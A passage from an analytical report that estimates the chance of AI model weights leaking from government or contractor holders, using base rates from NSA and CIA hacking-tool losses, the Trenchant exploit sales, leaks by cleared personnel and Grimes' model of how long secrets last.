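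Jian and EpMe exploit the same flaw, which two teams could have found independently. But they also lay out their data in memory almost identically and share arbitrary constants, including a two-character string that has no meaning in any language the researchers checked. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's EpMe had that code because it shared it with a sister tool that worked on Windows 2000. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the actual program files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions.

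They suggest three ways this could have happened. APT31 may have captured the tool while the NSA was using it against a Chinese target, or while the NSA was using it on someone else's network that APT31 was also watching. APT31 may instead have broken into the NSA's own infrastructure, which is the only one of the three that would resemble a theft from storage.

Model weights are much less exposed to capture during use. A hacking tool often has to run on the victim's machine, where an alert victim can copy it, but Venado's users never receive the weights. The tools on a staging server are a closer parallel, because an agency might also put a copy of a model on a less protected machine to make it easier to use. It is therefore reasonable to leave Buckeye and Jian out of the main count, though one of them may have begun with a theft.

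The two cases also show that a lack of alarms is weak evidence that no one else has the tools. Dark Reading's *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (2016) reports that the NSA did not tell manufacturers about the leak because its sensors had detected no misuse of the tools. When the report appeared in September 2016, Buckeye had been using its variant of DoublePulsar for almost six months. The sensors may have been looking for other tools. But if the Shadow Brokers had published nothing, Itkin and Cohen would have had no NSA files to compare with Jian, and people would probably still think it was a Chinese invention.

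### One loss, two or three

Martin's thefts and Pho's were two independent losses. If the Shadow Brokers or their supplier broke into NSA machines, that break-in was a third, but if they got their files from Martin or Pho, there were only two.

Some evidence links Martin to the Shadow Brokers. Hours before the first tools appeared, messages from his Twitter account asked for a meeting and mentioned a "shelf life" of three weeks. The FBI used the messages to obtain search warrants and also showed, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Was a Suspect In Shadow Brokers Leak*, that Martin had had access to the tools on sale. The Shadow Brokers went on publishing while he was in custody, so he was not the publisher, or at least not the only one. But as Schneier points out, they could have got the files from him or by hacking him.

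Pho's computer is another possible source. A theft from it in late 2014 would fit files from 2013, but a developer's home computer is an odd place for an analyst's working folder on the SWIFT operation.

There are also two ways to arrive at a count of one. The stricter is to count only losses in which tools demonstrably reached an outsider. Nobody has shown that for Martin, so if the Shadow Brokers' files came from Pho's computer, his is the only loss left. (This is narrower than the definition of a leak used here.)

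The other way is to treat all the losses as results of one failing. emptywheel's *How Hal Martin Stole 75% of NSA's Hacking Tools* (2017) blames the NSA for leaving required security fixes undone for three years after Edward Snowden, another contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. If weak controls explain all three losses, we learn roughly as much from them as we would from one loss about how often other agencies have such a failing.

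The count could also be higher than three. If the Shadow Brokers' files came from two separate thefts, and APT31 stole EpMe from NSA infrastructure, there were five losses. But an analyst working from press reports could easily count the same loss twice. For example, the Washington Post reported that an unnamed TAO employee was responsible for a breach discovered in the summer of 2015, and that employee was probably Pho.

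The table covers the same period as the CIA comparison. A holder-year is one agency's store kept for one year, so the period contains 16 holder-years for the NSA and 80 for an assumed five American holders. The five-holder columns include the CIA theft, and all the chances allow for uncertainty about the rate.

| NSA losses | What would have to be true | NSA rate per year | NSA, chance in three years | Five-holder rate per year | Average holder, chance in three years |
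|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only losses to outsiders count, and Pho was the Shadow Brokers' source | 0.09 | 23% | 0.03 | 9% |
| 2 | The Shadow Brokers' files came from Martin or Pho | 0.16 | 35% | 0.04 | 12% |
| 3 | All three losses were separate | 0.22 | 45% | 0.06 | 15% |
| 5 | The Shadow Brokers had two sources, and APT31 robbed an NSA store | 0.34 | 61% | 0.08 | 21% |

Three seems the best working figure for the number of separate losses. Court records establish that Martin and Pho took material separately, and neither man's collection is an obvious source for everything the Shadow Brokers published. Using three losses instead of the two assumed in the CIA comparison raises an average holder's chance of a leak within three years from 12% to 15%.

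The choice of years affects the estimated rate about as much as the number of losses counted. The table places each loss in the year it ended, because Martin's thefts began in the 1990s. Starting the NSA's exposure in 1996, the date of his oldest documents, would give 31 holder-years and roughly halve its rates. Counting only 2013 to 2017 would give a rate of 0.7 a year for three losses, but with the same selection bias as in the CIA case.

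All these rates also assume that the NSA has lost no more tools since 2017. Its director of security told Abdollah and Tucker in 2019 that the agency had tightened network security and increased its monitoring of employees, so its current rate of loss may well be lower than its average since 2011.

### When some holders are leakier than others

Of the four losses, three were at the NSA and one was at the CIA. The NSA may have been unusually leaky, but this could also be chance. If four losses fell at random on five equally leaky holders, some holder would suffer at least three of them about 14% of the time. With ten holders, the figure would be 4%. If the NSA had only two losses, making three in total, there would be no evidence of clustering, because at least two of three random losses among five holders would fall on the same holder about half the time.

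The NSA may also have had more tools, and more people with access to them, than other holders. If so, it would have lost more even if everyone were equally careful, and losses per person with access would be a fairer comparison than losses per agency.

Suppose the difference is real, and four agencies each have a rate of 0.0125 losses a year while the fifth has a rate of 0.2. The average rate of 0.05 implies a 14% chance of a loss within three years, but the actual chance is about 4% for each of the first four agencies and 45% for the fifth.

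The negative binomial model is a standard way to allow for such differences. It assumes that each holder has its own constant rate, and that these rates follow a gamma distribution with mean m. A further number, s, describes how similar the holders are. When s is large, they all have nearly the same rate. When s is small, most have a very low rate and a few have a high one. For a new holder about which nothing else is known,

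chance of at least one loss in t years = 1 − (s/(s + m × t))^s

This calculation is the same as the earlier one for an uncertain rate, with s replacing k + 0.5 and s/m replacing T. However, the gamma distribution now describes real differences between holders.

If m is 0.05 (four losses in 80 holder-years) and s is 0.5 (an invented value), half of all holders have a rate below about 0.023, and one in ten has a rate above about 0.135. The chance that a new holder has at least one loss in three years is then 1 − (0.5/0.65)^0.5, or about 12%, compared with 14% if every holder had the average rate. Clustering therefore makes little difference to the forecast for a single new copy, but it raises the chance of two or more losses from 1% to about 2%.

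It makes a much bigger difference once a holder has a record. With these values, the model starts each new holder with half a loss in ten years, then adds the holder's actual record. Sixteen years without a loss lower the estimated rate to 0.5/26, or 0.02 a year, and the three-year chance to 5%. Three losses in the same period, as at the NSA, raise the rate to 3.5/26, or 0.13 a year, and the chance to 32%. That is below the 45% in the table because the model assumes that some of the NSA's record was bad luck.

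Four losses are far too few to estimate s, so the 5% and 32% only illustrate how the model works. If holders do differ this much, an agency's own history of losing secrets is better evidence than the average for all agencies of whether its copy of the weights would leak.

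## Software exploits sold by a contractor's manager, 2022 to 2025

Government agencies buy some of their hacking tools from private companies, which keep copies. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, a senior employee of one such company, sold eight of its tools to a Russian broker. Even if the company's customers had guarded their own copies perfectly, he could still have sold the tools. Model weights can likewise leak from their developer, a government laboratory or anyone else who holds a copy.

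Williams worked for Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a phone or computer, and sells them only to the US government and close allies.

### How Williams took the tools

Williams is an Australian who once worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court, reports that he approached the broker in April 2022 under the name "John Taylor" and agreed to a first sale for about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each tool, including one for $2 million. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts were worth up to $4 million and he received $1.3 million. His job paid him more than $2.25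 million over the same years, so a high salary is a weak safeguard.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection. Williams, who had access to the network, copied the tools to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer in encrypted form. According to the Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), he stole seven tools between April 2022 and June 2025 and transferred the eighth between June and early August 2025.

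The company learned of the leak in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, because a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. It opened an investigation and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee it. The investigators found no break-in. In February 2025 the company suspended another employee, whom it reportedly suspected of leaking exploits and later fired. He denies leaking them.

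Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a contract for $500,000 and delivered the tool. When FBI agents interviewed him in July, he suggested that the thief had probably copied the code to something like an external drive, as he himself had done. In August they confronted him with evidence and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department puts the company's loss at $35 million. That figure appears to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The court eventually ordered him to pay $11.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

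### Whether it counts as a government loss

Williams' lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government ones. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026) calls them "U.S. Government Cyber Tools". For an estimate about model weights, it matters more that Trenchant developed the tools it lost. In that respect it was more like OpenAI than like the contractor that runs Los Alamos, so the case is better evidence about leaks from suppliers than from government-held copies.

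The eight thefts should count as one loss, since one person was responsible for all of them. In 2018, L3Harris bought the two firms that became Trenchant. Counting from then to the end of 2026 gives one loss in nine holder-years and a Jeffreys estimate of 0.17 losses a year, but this has the same selection bias as the CIA case. Adding Trenchant alone to the five assumed American agencies, which had four losses, raises an average holder's chance of a loss within three years from 15% to 17%. Instead adding ten contractors (an invented number) over the same nine years, with Trenchant the only one to have a loss, lowers the chance to 9%.

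### How firm the link with Coruna is

Press reports in 2026 linked Trenchant to Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones that had reached foreign spies and criminals. If the reports are right, some of the stolen tools may have ended up with those groups, but the published technical evidence doesn't establish this.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for versions of the iPhone's operating system released between 2019 and 2023. Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, in the hands of a surveillance company's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google did not name the kit's maker and wrote that it was unclear how the kit had spread.

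The *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) from iVerify, a mobile security company, concludes that the United States very likely built the kit and that someone then leaked or stole it. iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole was more careful in a webinar, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Kaspersky (2026) compared the kit's code with exploits from Triangulation, a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023, and is confident that the same author wrote the exploits that attack the core of the operating system in both. Russian officials had blamed the NSA for Triangulation.

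Even if all of this is right, it only makes an American author likely. For Coruna to have come from Williams, Trenchant must also have written the kit, and it must have leaked through his sales. The dates are compatible, and the broker did resell stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the Treasury, which identified it as Operation Zero, a company in St Petersburg (Zetter Zero Day, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*). But Williams admitted to selling eight components, and Coruna is a complete kit with 23 exploits, so he probably wasn't the source of all of it unless some components contained several exploits. Nextgov cites his case as proof that American exploits have leaked, but doesn't claim that Coruna was among them.

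Coruna should therefore not be added to the count of losses for now. If it came from Williams, that loss is already counted. If it leaked from another American store, it is a further loss, and if somebody captured it during an attack, it was not stolen from storage.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

A model may have several holders: the developer, an agency, the agency's contractor, an ally and a backup site. If their risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is the product of their separate chances of not leaking. With n holders, whose chances of a leak over some period are p1, p2 and so on up to pn,

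chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If four holders each independently have a 5% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. Adding the four chances gives a slightly higher figure, 20%, because it counts years with two leaks twice. With five holders the chance is 22.6%, and with ten it is 40%.

Real holders will not be equally secure, and the least secure one adds the most risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a leak is 10% for the developer, 5% for an ally, 3% for an agency and 2% for a backup site. The chance of at least one leak is then 18.7%. Closing the backup site would lower it to 17.1%, while halving the developer's risk would lower it to 14.2%. An agency deciding whether to take a copy should also consider how much risk its copy would add. The other three holders already bring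 the chance of a leak to 16.2%, so the agency's copy adds only about 2.5 percentage points. That increase gets smaller as the other holders become less secure, so its small size is a poor reason for the agency to be relaxed about its own copy.

### When holders fail together

Williams had access to the networks in both Washington and Sydney, and he took tools from both. An analyst who assumed the two offices were independent would have thought it very unlikely that both would lose tools in the same period. Copies of a model held at several laboratories could be linked in similar ways, because the laboratories might share hardware and software flaws and have the same company engineers install the weights.

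Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, which splits each holder's risk into a part of its own and a part that it shares with all the others. Let b be the shared part, as a fraction of each holder's leak rate. An event from the shared part hits every holder at once, so it counts only once in the total, while the n separate parts add up. For n holders that each have a chance p,

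chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(b + n × (1 − b))

With four holders at 5% a year each and half of the risk shared, the exponent is 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5. The chance of a leak is then 12% a year, the same as with two and a half independent holders. The table gives the results for four holders at this rate.

| Share of each holder's risk that is common to all | At least one leak | Two or more holders leak | All four leak |
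|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 1.4% | less than 0.001% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The average number of holders that leak is 0.2 a year in every row. Shared causes concentrate those leaks in fewer years. This is slightly better than spread-out leaks if the holders have identical copies of one model, since a thief needs only one copy and gains little from a second. It is worse if the holders have different models, or if the plan after a leak at one site is to rely on another.

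The good news also depends on how the 5% was estimated. A rate taken from past losses already includes losses from shared causes, so the table applies. A rate based on inspecting each holder's own locks, staff and logs would miss a flaw common to all of them, so the shared risk has to be added. If that risk is 2% a year, each holder's true risk is 6.9% and the chance of at least one leak rises from 18.5% to 20.2%.

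An intelligence service that wants the weights can study all the holders and target the one with the weakest security. A new holder with poor security could therefore add much more risk than its own history suggests, while one with better security than the rest might add almost none.

Shared causes raise the risk of a leak most when they weaken several of a single holder's defences at once. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting past the controls on copying, and an investigation afterwards has a 10% chance of missing him. If the two are independent, the chance that he succeeds and isn't caught is 1%. If he also oversees the investigation, as Williams did, it could be close to 10%. This is a reason to keep administrators who can access a copy of model weights away from the logs and from any inquiry into a leak.

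### Whether weights spread as exploits do

Hacking tools are easier than weights to copy during use, as the NSA cases illustrate, and Trenchant also had to deliver its tools to customers before they could be used. Google collected the complete Coruna kit from the criminals' websites, and in one case the criminals had mistakenly deployed a version that revealed the exploits' internal code names.

Exploits also have an established market. In September 2023 Operation Zero publicly offered between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits. No comparable market for stolen weights is publicly known, and fewer buyers could use them, because running a large model requires expensive hardware. Stolen weights would probably reach fewer parties than Coruna did, unless somebody published them.

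But a thief might find it easier to sell weights without being caught. Exploits stop working when the software changes, so Williams agreed to provide support, in one case for at least three months at $10,000 a month, which kept him in contact with the buyer. Weights need no such upkeep, so one delivery would be enough. The leak at Trenchant was discovered only because a tool was found for sale abroad. A foreign service that bought weights for its own use would have no reason to resell them.

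A stolen exploit can stay useful long after a fix exists, because many people don't update their phones. Coruna does not work on the latest iPhone software, and the newest versions it targets date from December 2023. Yet Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, traced more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that was still spreading kits from the Coruna and other families in over 47 countries in November 2026. Stolen weights, by contrast, lose value as better models appear.

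Governments also have more control over how many parties hold model weights than over how many hold an exploit. Several agencies could share one copy if they could all connect to its network, although classified networks make that harder and an ally may insist on its own copy. If five agencies each kept a copy with an independent 5% annual risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 22.6% a year. A single shared copy would attract more attention and have more users, but sharing would be riskier only if that copy were more than four times as likely to leak as each separate copy.

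## Document leaks by cleared people, and the rate per person

A count of leaks per agency or company ignores how many people have access at each one. About four million people hold American security clearances, meaning they are officially approved to see classified information, so a rate per person can draw on a much larger record than that of a handful of stores of hacking tools. Most of that record concerns documents. Cleared people leak documents often enough to support an estimate, and the US government has published figures for both the leaks and the number of cleared people.

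### Three mass leaks

Three people have each leaked hundreds of secret documents or more since 2010: Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira. The figures for how much they took, and for how many others could have taken it, are rough estimates from officials or the press.

| Leaker | Role | Others with similar access | Amount taken | Time until discovery | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
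| Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Up to three million users of the same network | About 750,000 documents | About four months | She confided in a former hacker, who reported her |
| Snowden, 2013 | Systems administrator for NSA contractors | About 1,000 NSA administrators | Up to 1.5 million documents | Nearly a year | Newspapers published some of them |
| Teixeira, 2022 to 2023 | Air National Guard IT specialist | An unknown share of more than a million people with top-secret clearance | Hundreds of documents | About 14 months | Documents spread from his online chat group to the wider internet |

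In all three cases, the authorities learned of the leak from outside. Teixeira's superiors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop, but they let him keep his access.

### Smaller leaks since 2024

More recent cases involve far fewer documents. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two top-secret documents about an American ally's military plans on 17 October 2024, photographed them and passed them on. The documents were on social media by the next day, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later, and he was sentenced to 37 months in prison.

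Nathan Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which is meant to catch employees who leak secrets. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offering it secrets. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he attached photographs of his identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but the FBI identified him from what he had left visible. An undercover agent then posed as the buyer. Cameras filmed Laatsch copying material onto a notepad at his desk and stuffing the pages into his socks, and he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park. He pleaded guilty in August 2026.

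Two other cases are still only allegations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator in Maryland who had held a top-secret clearance since at least 1995, was indicted on charges of giving documents to a Washington Post reporter. According to the Justice Department, investigators found a message in which he told the reporter he would go quiet for a while to see whether anyone asked questions. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor. Prosecutors allege that he "reached far outside his own duties" to obtain secrets for a partner who published them online (Justice Department, *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information*, 2026).

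Some leakers never meant to publish anything. David Slater, a civilian at the military command responsible for nuclear weapons, passed secrets about the war in Ukraine to someone he had met on a foreign dating site (AFOSI's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*). John Bolton, a former national security adviser, pleaded guilty to keeping classified information and sharing it with his family. Prosecutors said someone linked to the Iranian government had hacked his personal email and gained access to classified material (Law360's *John Bolton Pleads Guilty In Classified Info Case*).

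Five of these nine people had technical jobs: Snowden, Teixeira, Laatsch, Perez-Lugones and Brinksman. Technical staff are also the people who could access a file of model weights, so an average over all cleared people may understate the risk that they would leak it. However, the nine cases are well-publicised ones, not a random sample, and two of the five people have only been accused.

### How often agencies report a leak

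When a US intelligence agency believes that someone has disclosed classified information without permission, it sends a crimes report to the Justice Department (The Intercept, 2021). These reports are the closest thing to an official count of leaks. The Federation of American Scientists, which obtained the figures for 2009 to 2015, considers them a rough guide to the number of separate leaks each year.

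Agencies sent an average of 39 leak referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Intercept (2021) gives 71 for 2019 and 55 for the first three quarters of 2020. Later figures do not seem to be public, although the law requires reports to Congress every six months on investigations of leaks to the media (PolicyRisk's *Semiannual Reports on Investigations of Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information*).

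Few leak referrals lead to an identified suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010) reports that agencies made 183 referrals from 2005 to 2009, while the FBI opened 26 leak investigations and identified 14 suspects. A list of prosecuted leakers would therefore miss most leaks. The referrals also leave out any leak the agency never noticed, such as a document secretly given to a foreign intelligence service.

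### A rate for the whole cleared population

The last public counts put the cleared population at about four million. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* includes everyone eligible to see classified information, even those who did not have access at the time. The US Government Accountability Office later found significant reliability problems in the data that agencies submit on how they vet cleared people (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Even an error of half a million people would matter little compared with the other uncertainties in the rate.

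Four million cleared people over the 17 years from the start of 2010 to the end of 2026 amount to 68 million person-years. With three mass leaks in that time, the Jeffreys estimate is 3.5/68 million, or about 1 leak per 20 million person-years. At that rate, the 15,000 scientists sometimes cited as potential users of the model at Los Alamos would have a 0.08% chance of a leak per year.

The count of three leaves out the CIA programmer Joshua Schulte and the two NSA workers who took home large collections of secrets. They also had clearances, and including them nearly doubles the rate, to about 1 in 10 million.

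All referrals together averaged about 54 a year from 2009 to 2019, or 13 per million person-years, which is roughly 260 times the rate of mass leaks. At that rate, a group of 15,000 people would have an 18% chance of at least one leak in a given year.

The rate of mass leaks is a better guide to the theft of weights than the rate of small leaks. Such a theft resembles a small leak in that the thief needs only one file, just as Rahman needed only two documents. But many small leaks don't require copying a file, since an official can tell a reporter a secret over the phone, and Laatsch could write his down. Writing out a two-terabyte file by hand at one byte a second would take about 63,000 years, so a thief would need a drive or a network connection and enough time to move the file.

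### A model of how long secrets last

The physicist David Robert Grimes arrived at a much higher rate per person while trying to show that large conspiracies rarely stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of N people who share a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it comes out within t years is then

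chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks within a year. The rest converts a yearly rate to a probability in the usual way.

To find p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. One was PRISM, the NSA programme for collecting internet users' communications that Snowden revealed. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives a lower bound on p:

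p > 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p, per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes based his predictions on the PRISM estimate of about 4 in a million, the lowest of the three, rather than on a fit to all of them. At that rate, the formula gives a 6% chance of exposure in a year with 15,000 people.

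The formula has a flaw that matters for very large groups. Grimes treats the chance of a leak within a year as a yearly rate. Because a chance cannot exceed 1, the model never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret, so the result depends on the time unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used nearly the same rate but worked in weeks. It found that a secret shared by about 887,000 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of coming out within 45 weeks. The same calculation in years gives about three years. For 15,000 people, however, using p × N as the rate raises the answer only from 5.8% to 6.0%, and for smaller groups the difference is negligible.

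Readers found another error within days. The original paper also covered secrets whose keepers gradually die, and in those cases the chance that the secret had come out rose for some decades and then fell. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible and compared it to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula for a constant one. He accepted the point within an hour and a half, and the published fix, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the rate over time instead:

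chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−∫ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds), with s running from 0 to t

His main results assumed a constant number of people, so they did not change.

The corrected version is also right when the staff with access to the weights changes. If 50 people can copy the file in its first year and 20 in each of the next two, the exposure is 90 person-years. People who leave are no longer counted once they lose access, unless they have already made a copy. By contrast, the people in Grimes' model can still reveal what they know after they leave.

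### Why the two rates differ 80-fold

Grimes' rate of 4.09 per million person-years is about 80 times the rate of mass leaks among all cleared people, even though both calculations include Snowden. The difference comes almost entirely from the number of person-years in each.

Grimes in effect divides about 0.7 of a leak by 180,000 person-years (30,000 NSA staff for six years). The rate for the cleared population is 3.5 leaks divided by 68 million person-years. That is about five times as many leaks over 380 times as much exposure, so the rate is roughly 80 times lower.

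The exposure is larger because the cleared population is about 133 times the size of the NSA's staff and the period is nearly three times as long, since it continues after Snowden's leak. Both choices affect the rate for reasons that have little to do with how trustworthy people are. Most of the four million never have access to a collection worth leaking in bulk, so their rate is too low for people who do. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out and ended the period when they did, which makes his rate too high for the same reason as counting only the CIA store that failed.

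### Objections to the rate

Grimes' rate rests on only three cases, so it would be shaky even if he had chosen them at random. In the discussion that nmrqip started, another reader objected that one of the three rates was more than 50 times the other two, so nobody could derive a general value from them. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Bauch's reply is a fair defence of Grimes' original argument, since a low rate favours the conspirators and Grimes was arguing that they would fail anyway, but it doesn't justify using the rate as a best estimate of the risk from a particular group of people.

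The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most detailed criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), arguing that exposed secrets are a biased sample because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. Grimes had conceded in 2016 that this might make his rate too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. The two errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The PRISM rate should be 100 times higher if only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about the programme, and roughly 100 times lower if 100 similar programmes stayed secret for just as long.

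Hagen also objects to the headcounts, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people could expose a particular secret. Grimes answered a version of this objection in 2021. He argued that a small group could not keep a scientific fraud secret, because outside researchers would test the claims and discover it. That argument may hold for vaccines, but it does not apply to classified files, because outsiders cannot inspect them.

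The Tuskegee estimate depends on a questionable start date. Grimes counted from 1947, when, in his view, the availability of penicillin made the study unethical. Hagen points out that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting from then makes the period 40 years instead of 25, which lowers the rate to 2.6 per million, below the PRISM figure, and lowers the chance of a leak among 15,000 people from 6% to 4%.

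One of Hagen's objections doesn't apply to weights. He notes that leaks often fail to expose a secret because nobody believes them. Before Snowden, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance to little effect, and Snowden added proof. Stolen weights don't need separate proof, because whoever receives the file can run it.

### Counting the people who can copy the file

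People who can read a document can usually copy it too. Manning could download the documents she could read, and Rahman could print the ones he could read. Dividing the number of document leaks by the number of people with access therefore makes some sense. But users of a model cannot copy its weights, so 1,000 more users would add almost nothing to the risk of insider theft.

The relevant group is everyone who could copy the weights, including people who could give themselves that ability. If the allegations against Brinksman are true, he would not have been on a list of people whose duties involve the secret. For Los Alamos, 50 is a plausible guess that allows for some such people. The table compares the chances for 50 people with those for 15,000. Its last two rows assume that the number of people with access stayed constant, at 1,000 administrators from 2010 and at the 180 users of the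 CIA's network from 2011.

| Source of the rate | Leaks per million person-years | Chance in a year, 15,000 people | Chance in a year, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mass leaks, all cleared people | 0.05 | 0.08% | 0.0003% |
| Six mass thefts, all cleared people | 0.10 | 0.14% | 0.0005% |
| Grimes' PRISM estimate | 4.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| All leak referrals | 13 | 18% | 0.07% |
| Snowden, NSA administrators to 2026 | 88 | not applicable | 0.4% |
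| Schulte, users of the CIA network to 2026 | 520 | not applicable | 2.6% |

The first row's estimate of 0.0003% for 50 people is almost certainly too low, because most of the people counted in the underlying rate could never have copied anything comparable to model weights.

The rates in the last two rows are based on people with more similar access, but they are probably too high because they have the same selection bias as a rate from the CIA store alone. A fairer rate would divide by all the administrators, at every agency, who could have taken a large store of secrets. Nobody outside the government knows how many there are. If there were 20,000 (an invented figure), and only Snowden and Schulte had abused such access since 2010, the rate would be about 7 per million person-years, and the chance of a leak from a group of 50 people would be 0.04% a year.

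The number of administrators can also change greatly. After Snowden's leak, the NSA's director said he would cut the agency's administrators by about 90%. If he did so by the end of 2013, the exposure falls from 17,000 person-years to 5,300, and the estimate for 50 people rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. The cut would have made the agency safer, but it raises the estimated risk per administrator because the same single leak is divided by fewer person-years.

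### Whether risk grows in proportion to headcount

These calculations all assume that doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. Hagen agrees that a larger group is more likely to leak, other things being equal, but argues that the risk also depends on how an institution divides up its secrets and how professional its people are.

The referrals rose from 18 in 2015 to 120 in 2017, far too large a change for the number of cleared people to explain. In 2018 they fell by 27%, although the cleared population grew by 1.1% that fiscal year, according to the *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. Agencies' willingness to report leaks may account for some of the swing, and politics may account for some as well. Laatsch wrote in his email that the new administration's actions had prompted his offer. A cause like that affects many cleared people at once,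 so their decisions to leak are not independent.

Risk can grow more slowly than headcount if an agency gives access first to the people who need it most, and those people have the most power over the system. The first ten administrators may be able to copy the whole file and alter the logs, while the next forty can only replace disks under supervision. Risk can also grow faster than headcount, because a thief is harder to identify in a large group and managers may vet and supervise each person less carefully.

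A rule that two people must approve any copying changes how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of 50 administrators has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights (an invented figure). If one person can do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 4.9%. If it takes two, there are 1,225 possible pairs, each with a 1 in a million chance that both are willing, for a total of about 0.12%. Doubling the group to 100 roughly doubles the first figure but quadruples the second, to 0.5%. The actual risk under the rule could be lower, because two willing thieves would still have to find each other, or higher, because one could recruit or deceive a colleague.

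These effects matter most when a rate from a huge group is applied to a tiny one. Four million cleared people have produced about 0.2 mass leaks a year. If risk grows in proportion to headcount, a group of 50 would have an 80,000th of that rate, which is the 0.0003% a year in the table. If risk grows with the square root of headcount, the group would have about a 280th, or 0.07% a year. The record of mass leaks doesn't rule out either relationship. An estimate for Los Alamos should therefore start from groups of tens or hundreds of people who could copy a whole store, even though such groups provide fewer leaks to count.

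## Spies discovered late, and how to allow for leaks nobody has noticed

A count of publicly known losses misses some thefts by foreign spies. How long past spies went undetected gives some idea of how many it misses.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a rival state making one secret a top priority. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, code-named its effort against the project ENORMOUS and ran it from a separate office in New York, according to the CIA's *Venona*, a history based on decrypted Soviet telegrams.

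Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944 and had hired roughly half a million people by August 1945. Most worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand employees at most. There were also many smaller sites; the Nuclear Museum mentions a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and two laboratories in Canada.

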